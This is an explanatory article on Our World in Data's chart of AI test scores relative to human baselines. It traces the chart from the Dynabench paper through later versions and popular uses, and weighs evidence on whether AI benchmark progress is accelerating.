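# Our World in Data's chart of AI test scores against human performance: its origin, use and criticism

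## What the chart shows and how it was made

*Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) is a chart by Our World in Data (OWID), a charity-run publisher of data and charts on global problems. It plots the scores of AI systems on twelve well-known tests, from recognising handwritten digits to writing computer code, between 1998 and 2023. A horizontal line marks how well people did on the same tests. The curves start far below that line and climb towards it, and many cross it. AI systems took more than a decade to approach human performance in handwriting and speech recognition, but only a few years on several later tests.

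Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew the original chart for *Dynabench*, a paper on what is wrong with the kind of AI tests the chart shows. Our World in Data redrew it in 2022, and versions of it then spread as evidence that AI progress is accelerating and that machines have reached human level.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One benchmark on the chart, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), contains nine tasks with English sentences, all from existing collections (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). In one task, the system decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In another, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Developers run their system on the test items and upload the answers to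 a website, which scores each task and ranks systems on a public leaderboard by their average score across the nine tasks.

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people got on a benchmark, which the chart uses as "human performance". Wang and colleagues did not collect one for GLUE's nine tasks. They tested people only on a small separate set of diagnostic sentences. Nangia and Bowman provided the baseline a year later in *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and gave them brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five workers answered each test item, on up to 500 items per task, and for most tasks the majority answer counted as the human one. The average score was 87.1.

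Nangia and Bowman called this a conservative estimate, and results from one of the nine tasks suggest they were right. Their crowdworkers scored 66.4 at judging whether sentences are grammatical, while doctoral students in linguistics had scored 71.3 on the same task in an earlier study. So a human baseline depends on who took the test and how much they had practised.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score at or above the human baseline, or so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In 2018 Wang and colleagues judged that solving the GLUE benchmark was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods". When Nangia and Bowman published their human score in May 2019, the best system's score of 83.9 was only 3.2 points lower. By Kiela and colleagues' account, GLUE was saturated within a year of its release. Researchers had by then built a harder successor,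 SuperGLUE, and by 2021 machines led that leaderboard too.

### How to read the scale

Raw scores from different benchmarks have no common unit. GLUE averages scores from nine tasks, some of them correlations, while the score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the share of correct labels. To put them on one chart, its makers rescale each benchmark, setting an early AI score, the starting point, to -100 and the human baseline to 0. The zero line therefore marks the human score on every benchmark. A curve at -50 has closed half the gap between the starting point and the human baseline. A curve above zero means that an AI system scored higher than the people who took that test.

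The exact rule appears in Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 blog post in which Kiela and three co-authors at the company Contextual AI extended the original figure:

$$\text{plotted value} = \frac{X - \text{Human}}{|\text{StartingPoint} - \text{Human}|}$$

Here X is the system's score and Human is the human baseline. For the starting point, Kiela and his co-authors took the best AI result reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Researchers who introduce a benchmark usually try a few existing systems on it, to give later researchers a score to beat. The formula puts that first result at -1. OWID multiplies everything by 100, which changes only the axis labels.

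GLUE makes a convenient worked example, since all three numbers are on record. The best system that Wang and colleagues tried scored 70.0, so that is the starting point. The human baseline is 87.1. The system to place on the chart is BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in October 2018. *BERT* (2018), the paper by Jacob Devlin and three colleagues, gives its score on the official GLUE leaderboard as 80.5. Then

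$$\frac{80.5 - 87.1}{|70.0 - 87.1|} = \frac{-6.6}{17.1} \approx -0.39$$

which is -39 on OWID's scale. BERT had closed about 61% of the gap between the first systems and the crowdworkers. (The same paper also prints an average of 82.1, which would come out at -29. That average leaves out one of the nine tasks, on which no system of the time did well, so it does not match a human baseline that includes all nine.)

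Equal climbs on the chart represent equal shares of the gap between the first systems' score and the human score, and the size of that gap differs between benchmarks. On GLUE the gap was only 17.1 points, so one point of score moves the curve by nearly 6 units. On a benchmark with a gap of 50 points, one point would move it by 2. The highest possible position on the chart also varies. A perfect 100 on GLUE would sit at about +75, while a perfect score on another benchmark could lie just above zero.

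The formula also works only where a higher score is better. Speech researchers usually report the percentage of words that a system gets wrong. If the first system got 20% wrong and people got 5% wrong, the formula would place that system at +1, above the humans. Such error rates must be converted to accuracies first. Kiela and his co-authors do not describe this conversion, but the published curves make sense only if they made it.

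### Four versions

The Dynabench figure of April 2021 has six benchmarks. MNIST tests recognition of handwritten digits, Switchboard tests transcription of conversations, and ImageNet tests labelling of photographs. In SQuAD 1.1, a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage; SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. The sixth benchmark is GLUE. The figure sets each benchmark's starting point at -1 and the human baseline at 0.

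Kiela and colleagues put the figure on the first page of their paper. They wrote that machines once needed decades to pass estimates of human performance on a benchmark and now routinely do so within a few years. They argued that this does not mean machines have acquired human-like language abilities, because systems that beat the human baseline still fail on simple examples and in real use. They argued that much of the trouble lies in the benchmarks, which contain accidental regularities that let systems score well without fully having the ability being tested. If they are right, the steep curves partly reflect benchmarks becoming less useful as tests.

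Their remedy was to replace static tests with tests that people keep rewriting to defeat current models. Dynabench, the platform that gives the paper its name, is a website where a person faces a working AI model and tries to write an example that it will get wrong but that another person would get right. Other people check the example. The collected examples serve to test models and to train better ones, and the next round of writing starts against the improved models. The platform opened with four tasks:

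- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- answering questions about a passage
- judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral
- detecting hate speech

Kiela and colleagues discussed objections to Dynabench, including its cost. Each example in an earlier adversarial dataset had cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with roughly $0.50 and $0.64 in two conventional datasets. They hoped the new tests would make up for the extra cost by staying useful for longer. Another objection was that nobody can compare results over time if the test keeps changing. They replied that machine translation researchers already accept this, since scores from the 2014 and 2016 editions of the field's annual contest are not comparable either. That is a fair answer, but a test that changes with every round has no fixed starting point or human baseline, so it would be hard to plot Dynabench's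 own results on the kind of chart used to introduce it.

OWID published its first version of the chart in December 2022, in *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), an essay by its founder, Max Roser. It was a static image titled "Language and image recognition capabilities of AI systems have improved rapidly". It set the starting point at -100 instead of -1 and presented the tests as areas of ability, such as handwriting recognition. The essay's text now has only "different domains", but a copy from the month of publication, the World Economic Forum's *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* (2022), has "five different domains". Six benchmarks probably became five domains because both versions of SQuAD test reading comprehension.

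By the following summer Kiela considered his own figure "hopelessly outdated". The 2023 extension carries no exact date, but its image files sit in a folder for July 2023. It adds six benchmarks, all of them for language models:

- SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE
- HellaSwag, on choosing the likely continuation of a described scene
- MMLU, a test of knowledge across many academic subjects
- GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems in words
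- HumanEval, on writing short computer programs
- BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a selection of reasoning tasks that earlier models had done badly on

The 2021 paper discusses SuperGLUE, but its figure has no curve for it. Contextual AI added the benchmark when it published two plots, one of language-model benchmarks and another that laid the new results over the old figure.

The later points also come from a different way of testing. Researchers trained BERT and its contemporaries on thousands of examples from each benchmark before testing them. After OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a large model could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, researchers began to test models with a handful of examples or none. This method is harder for the models, and Kiela and his co-authors noted that it makes the newer curves slightly less steep.

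The interactive OWID chart came last. Its data record, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), is dated 2 April 2024, the day OWID's staff retrieved the 2023 post. The record holds twelve series, one for each of the six old and six new benchmarks. The results fall in 19 years, only four of them before 2009, so the early part of the chart is based on few measurements. OWID files the data under the title of the 2021 paper, which is misleading because half of the benchmarks are not in that paper's figure.

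Our World in Data (OWID) appears to have had no interactive version of the chart before April 2024. An undated copy of its list of AI charts doesn't include one, even though the copy links to Threads, a social network that opened in July 2023. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with the data record. People who shared "the OWID chart" in 2023 were therefore almost certainly sharing the static image from December 2022, which covers five domains and lacks the newer language-model benchmarks.

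| Version | Date | Benchmarks | Title | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynabench figure | April 2021 | MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, GLUE | "Benchmark saturation over time for popular benchmarks" (caption) | Kiela and colleagues |
| 2022 OWID chart | December 2022 | Five domains, from handwriting recognition to language understanding | "Language and image recognition capabilities of AI systems have improved rapidly" | Dynabench figure |
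| 2023 extension | July 2023 | The original six, plus SuperGLUE, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and BBH | "Plotting Progress in AI" (blog post) | Contextual AI |
| Interactive OWID chart | 2 April 2024 | The same twelve, 1998 to 2023 | "Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance" | 2023 extension |

OWID has not added a score since. Its data record sets 365 days between updates, so a new version was due in April 2025. On 17 November 2026 the chart's page listed the next update for 17 December, and on 3 December it listed 3 January 2027. The date seems to stay about a month ahead, so it deserves little trust. The curves still end in 2023, and no system released in 2024 or later appears on them.

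## Who used the chart, and what they said it showed

Kiela and colleagues drew their figure in 2021 to introduce a complaint about benchmarks, but others soon used it for a different purpose. In their 2023 post for Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors wrote that "key scientists and publications" had used the figure as a quick way to demonstrate accelerating progress. As an example, they linked to a May 2022 article in *Science*, published seven months before OWID's first version of the chart.

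Kiela and his co-authors, who made the chart, did not object to this use. They wrote that, even with newer benchmarks added, the time from a benchmark's introduction to its solution was still very different from what it had been before "the AI revolution". So they endorse the claim that systems now pass benchmarks faster than they once did. But they had argued against the claim that machines have reached human level, and in 2023 they still thought that "our ability to gauge these abilities has never been worse". Most later users repeated both claims, and some made them stronger.

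The published uses show how widely the chart spread and what people told their audiences about it, but not whether it changed anyone's mind, because none of the people who used it measured their audience's beliefs before and after.

### Roser's essay and its copies

Max Roser's essay of 6 December 2022 for Our World in Data brought the 2022 OWID chart to general readers. Roser reviews eight decades of computing to ask what might come next. The chart appears early, after a timeline of notable AI systems that begins with Claude Shannon's maze-solving robotic mouse of 1950, and he uses it to describe the previous two decades. He writes that ten years earlier no machine could reliably recognise language or images at a human level, but that AI systems "are now beating humans in tests in all these domains".

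As further evidence of fast change, he then shows nine AI-generated images, from a crude black-and-white face made in 2014 to a photorealistic scene generated from a written description. He also shows PaLM, a Google language model, explaining jokes.

To discuss the future of AI, Roser uses a separate chart of the computation used to train AI systems instead of the test scores. By his account, this computation doubled roughly every 20 months for six decades, and about every six months after 2010. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had used this kind of trend to estimate a 50% probability of "transformative AI" by 2040, a term Roser uses for AI that could change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He concludes that AI should be "at the center of our attention" and that everyone should be able to form an opinion on where it is heading, and he points readers to OWID's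 collection of AI data to help them do so.

The essay therefore relies fairly little on the chart of test scores. The chart supports the claim that AI has already changed quickly, which makes further large changes easier to believe. Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on the chart, so someone who rejected the chart entirely would still have to address the forecast.

Roser also qualifies the chart. In the main text, he writes that the performance of these systems outside standardised tests is "mixed", and that in some real-world cases they still do much worse than people. He contrasts this with cheap, working products such as dictation and photo sorting on phones. In one endnote, he writes that AI models can fail in surprising ways outside tests and do not reliably match people. In another, he warns readers not to overstate the speed-up, because it depends partly on when researchers began to compare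 machines with humans.

The chart's heading used to make a much stronger claim. In the copy that the World Economic Forum published in December 2022, the heading says that AI systems' abilities with language and images "are now comparable to those of humans". Other reposts have the same heading, so it was probably Roser's own. The first sentence below it says that these capabilities "have developed very rapidly". OWID's current page uses that sentence in place of the old heading.

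The new heading fits the text better. Roser's paragraphs support a claim about test scores, and he says results elsewhere are mixed, so "comparable to those of humans" went further than his evidence. It is unclear exactly when OWID changed the heading, but it was in the roughly three years between the first reposts and an archived copy from 4 March 2026, which has the new one. Roser declares only one revision, in October 2024, which he describes as a few adjustments to grammar and layout.

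The forum, which is best known for its yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, kept Roser's "mixed" paragraph but none of his endnotes. Its readers got the general caution about tests without the specific one about the speed-up. (Since the forum's copy has no endnotes at all, it doesn't settle whether those two were in Roser's first version.)

The forum's editors also put a short summary at the top, in which Roser "predicts" that by 2040 there will "likely" be a transformative AI system that can match the human brain. But the estimate was Cotra's, and its 50% probability means an even chance, not "likely". The claims in the summary and the heading are both stronger than anything in Roser's text.

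OWID made such copying easy by publishing its charts under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reproduce them in any medium if they credit the source and authors. The licence does not require anyone to include the caveats, but some people did. The popular-science website ZME Science covered the same five domains in an article with a confident headline, *AI can now outperform humans in 5 key cognitive ways*, but the article warns that AI is not necessarily better than people at these tasks and can "fail in spectacular ways" in the real world. The wording is close to Roser's endnote, so the writer may well have read it there. The article is undated but mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a week before Roser's essay, so it is only weak evidence that the endnote is early.

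Aurora University's Phillips Library used the chart in *History of AI and Neural Networks*, a page in its guide to ChatGPT and higher education. The librarians credit the chart to Roser, give its original title and licence, and link to the full essay, which contains his caveats.

### "The AI Dilemma"

On 9 March 2023, days before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of social media companies, and had worked on the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, introduced them. The audience included people from the technology industry, and Harris thought one of them was a co-founder of Apple's voice assistant Siri. Harris said worried people inside the industry had asked him and Raskin to speak out.

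They argued that a handful of companies were racing to release large language models before anyone knew how to do so safely, much as social media companies had raced for attention. The pace of progress is central to this argument because laws and institutions would have time to catch up if AI improved slowly.

In the part of the talk about pace, Raskin first described a 2021 forecasting contest with a $30,000 prize. The forecasters had expected AI to reach 52% accuracy on competition-level mathematics problems in four years, and it passed 50% in less than one. Then he showed the chart and told the audience that AI was "beating tests as fast as we can make them". He explained that one line was "human ability" and each coloured line was a different kind of test. He said AI had at first taken 20 years to reach the human line, but by 2020 it was solving tests about as fast as people could create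 them. "So you can imagine what happens 2021, 2022, 2023," he said.

Raskin did not say where the chart came from. His description fits both the Dynabench figure and the 2022 OWID chart, and the versions with twelve benchmarks did not exist yet. People who call it the OWID chart may be right, but the talk is not enough to confirm it.

Roser wrote that handwriting and speech recognition took "more than a decade" to approach human performance, while Raskin said it took 20 years. Raskin also spoke of human ability rather than of the people who took each test, as Roser had. He said nothing at this point about systems failing outside tests. Both speakers did mention benefits of AI, which Raskin had used in his own work on animal communication, and one of them allowed that progress "might tap out" while discussing a different set of results. But neither said that the chart's makers doubted the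 tests.

Raskin also asked his listeners to imagine three years of data missing from the chart. About four months later, Contextual AI published real results for those years, which partly support him. Kiela and his co-authors found that systems were again rapidly approaching saturation on the newer benchmarks, and that HellaSwag, which they called very challenging, was "basically solved". But the newer curves were slightly less steep, and systems had made less progress on BIG-Bench Hard. Progress was still fast, but it was not speeding up in the way Raskin had invited people to imagine.

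Raskin closed this part of the talk by describing what it feels like "to live in the double exponential". The chart can't support that phrase, because a test score has a maximum and so no curve on the chart can keep growing exponentially. He had introduced the term earlier for a different claim, that models had begun to produce their own training data and to speed up computer code, and so could help to improve themselves. Repeating it right after the chart made the test scores look like evidence for self-improvement, which they do not measure.

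### TIME and Visual Capitalist

TIME used the 2023 extension almost at once, in Henshall's (2023) article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, published on 2 August. The article's chart plotted nine of the twelve benchmarks, with the claim that AI was overtaking people at new tasks at an increasing rate. In the text, Henshall writes that AI can now "recognize images and speech better than humans". Roser had limited the same claim to tests, but Henshall leaves out that limit and gives no warning about how these systems perform outside tests.

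The article, which appeared a week after a US Senate hearing on regulating AI, made the test scores part of a case that AI might soon be dangerous. Henshall quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal, who said his constituents described recent advances as "scary". The article ends with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had told the senators that within two or three years AI could give a wide range of people scientific know-how that even experts lacked, and that some might use it to cause havoc, especially in biology.

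Henshall expects progress to continue because AI developers are using more computation, more data and better algorithms. Training an early neural network in 1957 took about 700,000 operations, and training GPT-4 took an estimated 21 septillion (21 followed by 24 zeros). Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, had found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the computing budget every nine months. Epoch's researchers also expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2026. Henshall raises this as a possible obstacle, but quotes three experts who thought it unlikely to stop progress.

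Test scores are secondary in Henshall's TIME article, as they are in Roser's essay, but they are important to its argument. Growth in computation matters to TIME's readers only if it makes AI systems more capable. Henshall's evidence that it does is the benchmark chart, a famous victory at the board game Go, and a few exams that AI systems had passed. If benchmark scores exaggerate ability, the inputs will still grow, but it becomes less clear how much they improve AI systems.

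Three weeks later the chart appeared at Visual Capitalist, a publisher of infographics. Belan (2023), in *AI vs. Humans*, drew a new graphic from Contextual AI's data and wrote that AI "has surpassed human performance in quite a few areas" and would probably do so in others. Belan explains that the data come from benchmarks, each designed around a particular skill. But Belan also describes the graphic as showing whether models have "reached human levels of skill", which treats a test score as a measure of the skill itself. Visual Capitalist posted the graphic again on its app, Voronoi, apparently in May 2024, judging by the date in the image's file name.

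TIME and Visual Capitalist both relied on a Contextual AI blog post, which Kiela and his co-authors end with a pitch for the company's work on language-model products for businesses. This is probably not a serious problem for the data, since they took the scores from published results and printed their formula. In the same post, they warn that tiny changes in how a test is scored can lead to very different results, and that researchers don't know how to evaluate many aspects of language models at all.

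### *Situational Awareness* and beyond

Aschenbrenner (2024), who had worked at OpenAI, made the most ambitious argument of anyone who used the chart. In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, and a race between the United States and China to build it. He used the interactive OWID chart, then about two months old, and linked to it with all twelve benchmarks selected. He wrote in the caption that AI systems "are rapidly reaching or exceeding human-level in many domains".

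In the text beside it he writes that widely used benchmarks once took decades to crack and "now it feels like mere months". Kiela and colleagues had written in 2021 that it took "a few years". Aschenbrenner's own examples fit their wording better than his:

- Researchers released MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, in 2020. He calls it basically solved three years later, with the best models at about 90%.
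- On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics released in 2021, the best models went from about 5% to 50% in a year. They passed 90% only shortly before he wrote.
- On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best model he cites scored about 60%, against roughly 80% for people with doctorates in the field. He expected it to fall within one or two generations of models.

These results came quickly, and the first-year results on MATH are the surprise Raskin had described to his audience. But they show benchmarks lasting for years. The best support for "months" is SuperGLUE, which Contextual AI says was saturated in under a year, faster than GLUE. Aschenbrenner does write "feels like", which softens his claim somewhat.

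He is more careful about the human comparison. He calls comparing AI with human intelligence "difficult and flawed", and he grants that GPT-4 was better than bright school pupils at some tasks and unable to do others. He also answers the common objection that models may have seen benchmark questions during training. He says that the leading companies work hard to keep test questions out of their training data, and that an analysis by the company Scale AI found no such problem with the leading developers' models. His reply doesn't address Kiela and colleagues' objection about accidental regularities in the tests, which can help a system even on questions it has never seen.

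Like Roser and Henshall, he bases his forecast on growth in computation and better algorithms. He estimates that each adds about half an order of magnitude a year, or a tenfold gain every two years. He forecasts steady growth, and says that believing this requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph". His prediction for 2027 does not depend on the claim that AI is mastering benchmarks ever faster.

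The chart also reached people with no professional interest in AI. The Lausanne Movement used the comparison in *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, an undated report for its worldwide network of evangelical Christians. The report states that AI capabilities "now surpass human performance in many tasks", including reading comprehension and language understanding. It credits this to OWID and the Dynabench paper, though Kiela and colleagues argued in that paper against drawing such a conclusion about language.

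## Does the chart show that progress is speeding up?

Max Roser raised the main difficulty in an endnote to his Our World in Data essay, where he warns readers not to overstate the speed-up. He writes that researchers could have started testing language understanding much earlier, and the chart would then show much slower progress in it.

GLUE shows how much a test's release date affects its curve. Researchers released it in 2018, and by July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, above the crowdworkers' 87.1, as Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues reported in *SuperGLUE* (2019). The chart shows this as a climb of little more than a year. If someone had released the same nine tasks in 1998, alongside MNIST, the programs of the time would probably have done little better than guessing on many of them, and the curve would have stayed near the bottom for most of two decades before rising steeply.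 With the same AI systems, it would have crossed the zero line on the same day in 2019, but 21 years after the test's release.

Roser's endnote is about how long a curve takes to reach the zero line. A reader may also judge speed by the curve's steepness, which depends on which score the chart's makers put at the bottom of the scale.

### How the starting point changes a curve

SuperGLUE has eight tasks. Before releasing it, Wang and colleagues tried several systems on them. The crudest always gave the most common answer and scored 47.1. BERT scored 69.0, and a version of BERT with extra training on related data scored 71.5. The human baseline was 89.8. The chart's rule takes the best of the machine results as the starting point, so 71.5 sits at -100. If the scale started from the most common answer instead, the same 71.5 would come out at

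$$\frac{71.5 - 89.8}{|47.1 - 89.8|} = \frac{-18.3}{42.7} \approx -0.43$$

which is -43 on OWID's scale.

| Result on SuperGLUE | Score | Position if the best first system is the start | Position if the most common answer is the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 47.1 | -233 | -100 |
| BERT | 69.0 | -114 | -49 |
| BERT with extra training | 71.5 | -100 | -43 |
| People | 89.8 | 0 | 0 |

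On both scales, the curve crosses the zero line when a system first scores above 89.8. But the curve rises 100 units from the best initial system to that line on one scale and 43 on the other, so the second curve is less than half as steep.

Both choices are defensible, but they can mislead readers who compare slopes between benchmarks, because "the best first system" was much better in 2019 than it had been a year earlier. BERT had closed most of the gap to human performance on GLUE, where it sits at -39, but it sits at -114 on SuperGLUE, below the bottom of the scale.

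SuperGLUE's designers built the benchmark to fit between what BERT could do and what most educated English speakers could do. They asked other researchers for tasks, received about 30 proposals, and tested both a BERT-based system and people on the ones that met their other criteria. They dropped tasks that were too easy for the machine or too hard for people without extensive training. They also kept the two hardest tasks from GLUE. If AI improves at a steady rate, the time it takes to close such a gap depends mostly on how wide the designers made it. They expected the gaps to be "challenging to close", but systems closed them within two years. This is evidence that progress was faster than these experts expected, but not that it was speeding up.

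MNIST is stretched the most. Contextual AI did not publish the raw MNIST scores, but the best systems of 1998 already misread fewer than 1% of the digits, and people are commonly said to misread about 0.2%. The climb from -100 to the zero line is therefore less than one percentage point, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 digits in the test. The same climb on SuperGLUE is 18.3 points.

MNIST's long, slow line is the chart's main example of slow early progress. The line starts in 1998, when machines could already read handwritten digits well, so it records the removal of the last rare errors, which are often the hardest to fix. If the chart had started when digit readers were still poor, the first stretch of the line would probably have been much steeper.

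### Which benchmarks are on the chart

A benchmark gets onto the chart by being well known. The caption of the Dynabench figure calls its six benchmarks "popular", and Kiela and colleagues discuss a much harder one in the same paper without plotting it. This is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a test of whether one sentence follows from another. People wrote its examples over three rounds, trying each time to fool current models. Systems that scored above 90% on two conventional datasets for the same task could not get past 50% on the second and third rounds, where guessing would give about 33%. GPT-3, tested with a few examples, was barely above chance. With ANLI included, the 2021 figure would have had one line ending far below zero. (ANLI is hardly a typical benchmark either, since its authors built it to defeat the models of the day.)

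The date of the figure can also make progress look as if it is speeding up. To reach the zero line in time for a figure drawn in 2021, a benchmark from 1998 could take 23 years, while one from 2018 had three at most. If a chart mostly shows benchmarks that machines have beaten, its recent lines will be short and steep even when the typical benchmark lasts as long as it ever did. The older lines are probably skewed toward slow progress, because the tests that programs mastered quickly in the 1990s are not famous now and few people would think of plotting them. The 2023 extension is somewhat less skewed toward beaten benchmarks because it includes BIG-Bench Hard, on which systems were still well short of the human baseline.

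Contextual AI found slightly flatter curves for newer benchmarks. Researchers tested models on these benchmarks with few or no examples, which is harder, so the flatter curves aren't evidence of a slowdown, and progress may even have been faster.

### Thousands of benchmarks

A much larger sample reduces the problem of hand-picked tests. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, gathered results for 3,765 language and image benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded their scores. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others together. A chart of famous benchmarks therefore draws on a small and unusual group.

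Ott and colleagues then sorted 1,079 curves of record scores, from 654 benchmarks, by their shape:

- 460 rose more or less continuously
- 378 rose early and then flattened
- 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped

They concluded that many benchmarks quickly approached saturation or stagnation, especially in recent years. This far broader evidence supports the impression the chart gives that newer benchmarks saturate sooner. But they also found that gains on particular tasks followed no clear pattern and came in unexpected bursts. A flat curve can mean that a benchmark has reached its ceiling, that methods have stalled, or that researchers have lost interest.

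They faced a similar problem in choosing a starting point. For example, the sensible floor on a yes-or-no test with equal numbers of each answer is 50%, because guessing achieves that. Finding such floors and realistic ceilings for thousands of benchmarks would have been too much work, so they measured each improvement as a share of the distance between the first and last record scores. This method shows when the gains came, but not how large they were compared with gains on other tests.

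The study is now dated, since its scores run only to mid-2021. Ott and colleagues estimate that Papers With Code held about a third of record results. They present the work mainly as a study of how researchers use benchmarks, rather than of how capable AI has become.

### Putting benchmarks on a common scale

To tell whether AI is improving faster, one needs to know how much harder each new benchmark is than the last. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession may be misleading, because nobody knows their relative difficulty. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated each benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

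The method relies on models that took more than one test. Suppose model A took only an old test, model C took only a new one, and model B took both. If B beat A on the old test and C beat B on the new one, C is probably better than A, although they have no test in common. With enough overlapping results, a computer can estimate the distances between models as well as their order. Ho and colleagues used this equation:

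$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The slope α describes how sharply a benchmark separates models. Ho and colleagues computed the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce their 1,324 known scores, which came from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

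They put GPT-4 at 1.60 on this scale and the strongest setting of GPT-5 at 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, the equation predicts scores of about 83% and 93%. On one with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, it predicts about 40% and 66%. The same advance in capability adds 10 percentage points to one score and 26 to the other, so the steepness of a single benchmark's curve is a poor guide to how fast capability is advancing.

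This scale has no human baseline and no starting point. The benchmark WinoGrande is set at zero only because the scale needs a zero somewhere. The scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* shows how this assumption can fail. When the lab added people's scores to the full set of benchmarks, average people came out above experts, because they had mostly taken common-sense tests that are easy for humans and were hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult scientific ones. The lab dropped eight of these common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which is on the OWID chart. The assumption works better when only AI models are compared, though some models are still unusually good at programming or at images.

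Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. This speed-up of 1.95 times fell just short of the threshold of 2 they had set for declaring an acceleration. When they tested their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the detector alongside other evidence.

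Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's newer data, which cover a longer period, the pace of improvement rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. This is largely the same finding in different units, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a broader test. Its researchers took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity at a fixed date. They then checked which curve best predicted results that it had not yet seen. Three measures had sped up:

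- the capabilities index
- an index built from mathematics tests
- the "time horizon" calculated by the research group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time

Two straight lines usually fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of programming puzzles called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch's researchers also warned that the three measures that sped up are mostly about mathematics and programming. Models are easier to train in those areas because computers can check answers automatically, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

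Epoch AI's trend shows the record score on the index rising by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once, rather than continuously. It may have sped up again since. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts the latest record at 174, while a 14-point trend starting from the first reasoning model on the list would have reached only about 167 by November 2026. One record is weak evidence for a new trend, especially as the estimates change when Epoch recalculates the index. Globaia has GPT-4 at 122, and Epoch's trend data has it at 126.

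The OWID chart's data end in 2023, before the best-supported speed-up began in 2024. The index is of little help for earlier years, because Epoch warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. This kind of evidence could therefore neither confirm nor refute Raskin and TIME when they told their audiences in 2023 that AI was overtaking people at an increasing rate.

### The Y-axis problem

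Some critics doubt that any of these scales can measure a speed-up. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that people cannot learn anything real from the shape of a benchmark plot unless the scores have natural units, which most do not. Suppose the best score on a test goes from 10 to 20 to 30 to 40 over four years. The same scores, with the models in the same order, would describe steady progress if each extra ten points took the same amount of ability, an acceleration if each took twice as much as the last, and a slowdown if each took half as much.

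In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) applies the argument to the more sophisticated measures. METR's time horizon has a natural unit, minutes, but it is not obvious that ability grows in proportion to minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If time horizon measured ability directly, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Plotting the logarithm of the minutes removes this absurd result, and also turns the exponential curve into a nearly straight line.

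Lewis objects that the capabilities index takes its units from the S-shaped curve in the equation. The method assumes that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If that is wrong, the apparent speed-up could come from the tests. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test the mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning that suit reasoning models. METR's set of tasks also combines short, easy tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, and its trend bends near the point where the two groups meet. The two measures might therefore agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, though Lewis calls the evidence for this "far from conclusive".

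The best reply is that the equation already allows for sharper tests, because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. Lewis accepts that this would solve the problem if the benchmarks shared one basic curve, so the disagreement is about how far they depart from it. Epoch's researchers also got similar results when they prepared the data in four different ways, including one designed to stop frequent model releases from looking like faster progress. Lewis agrees that the broad picture of rising ability would hold with a different curve.

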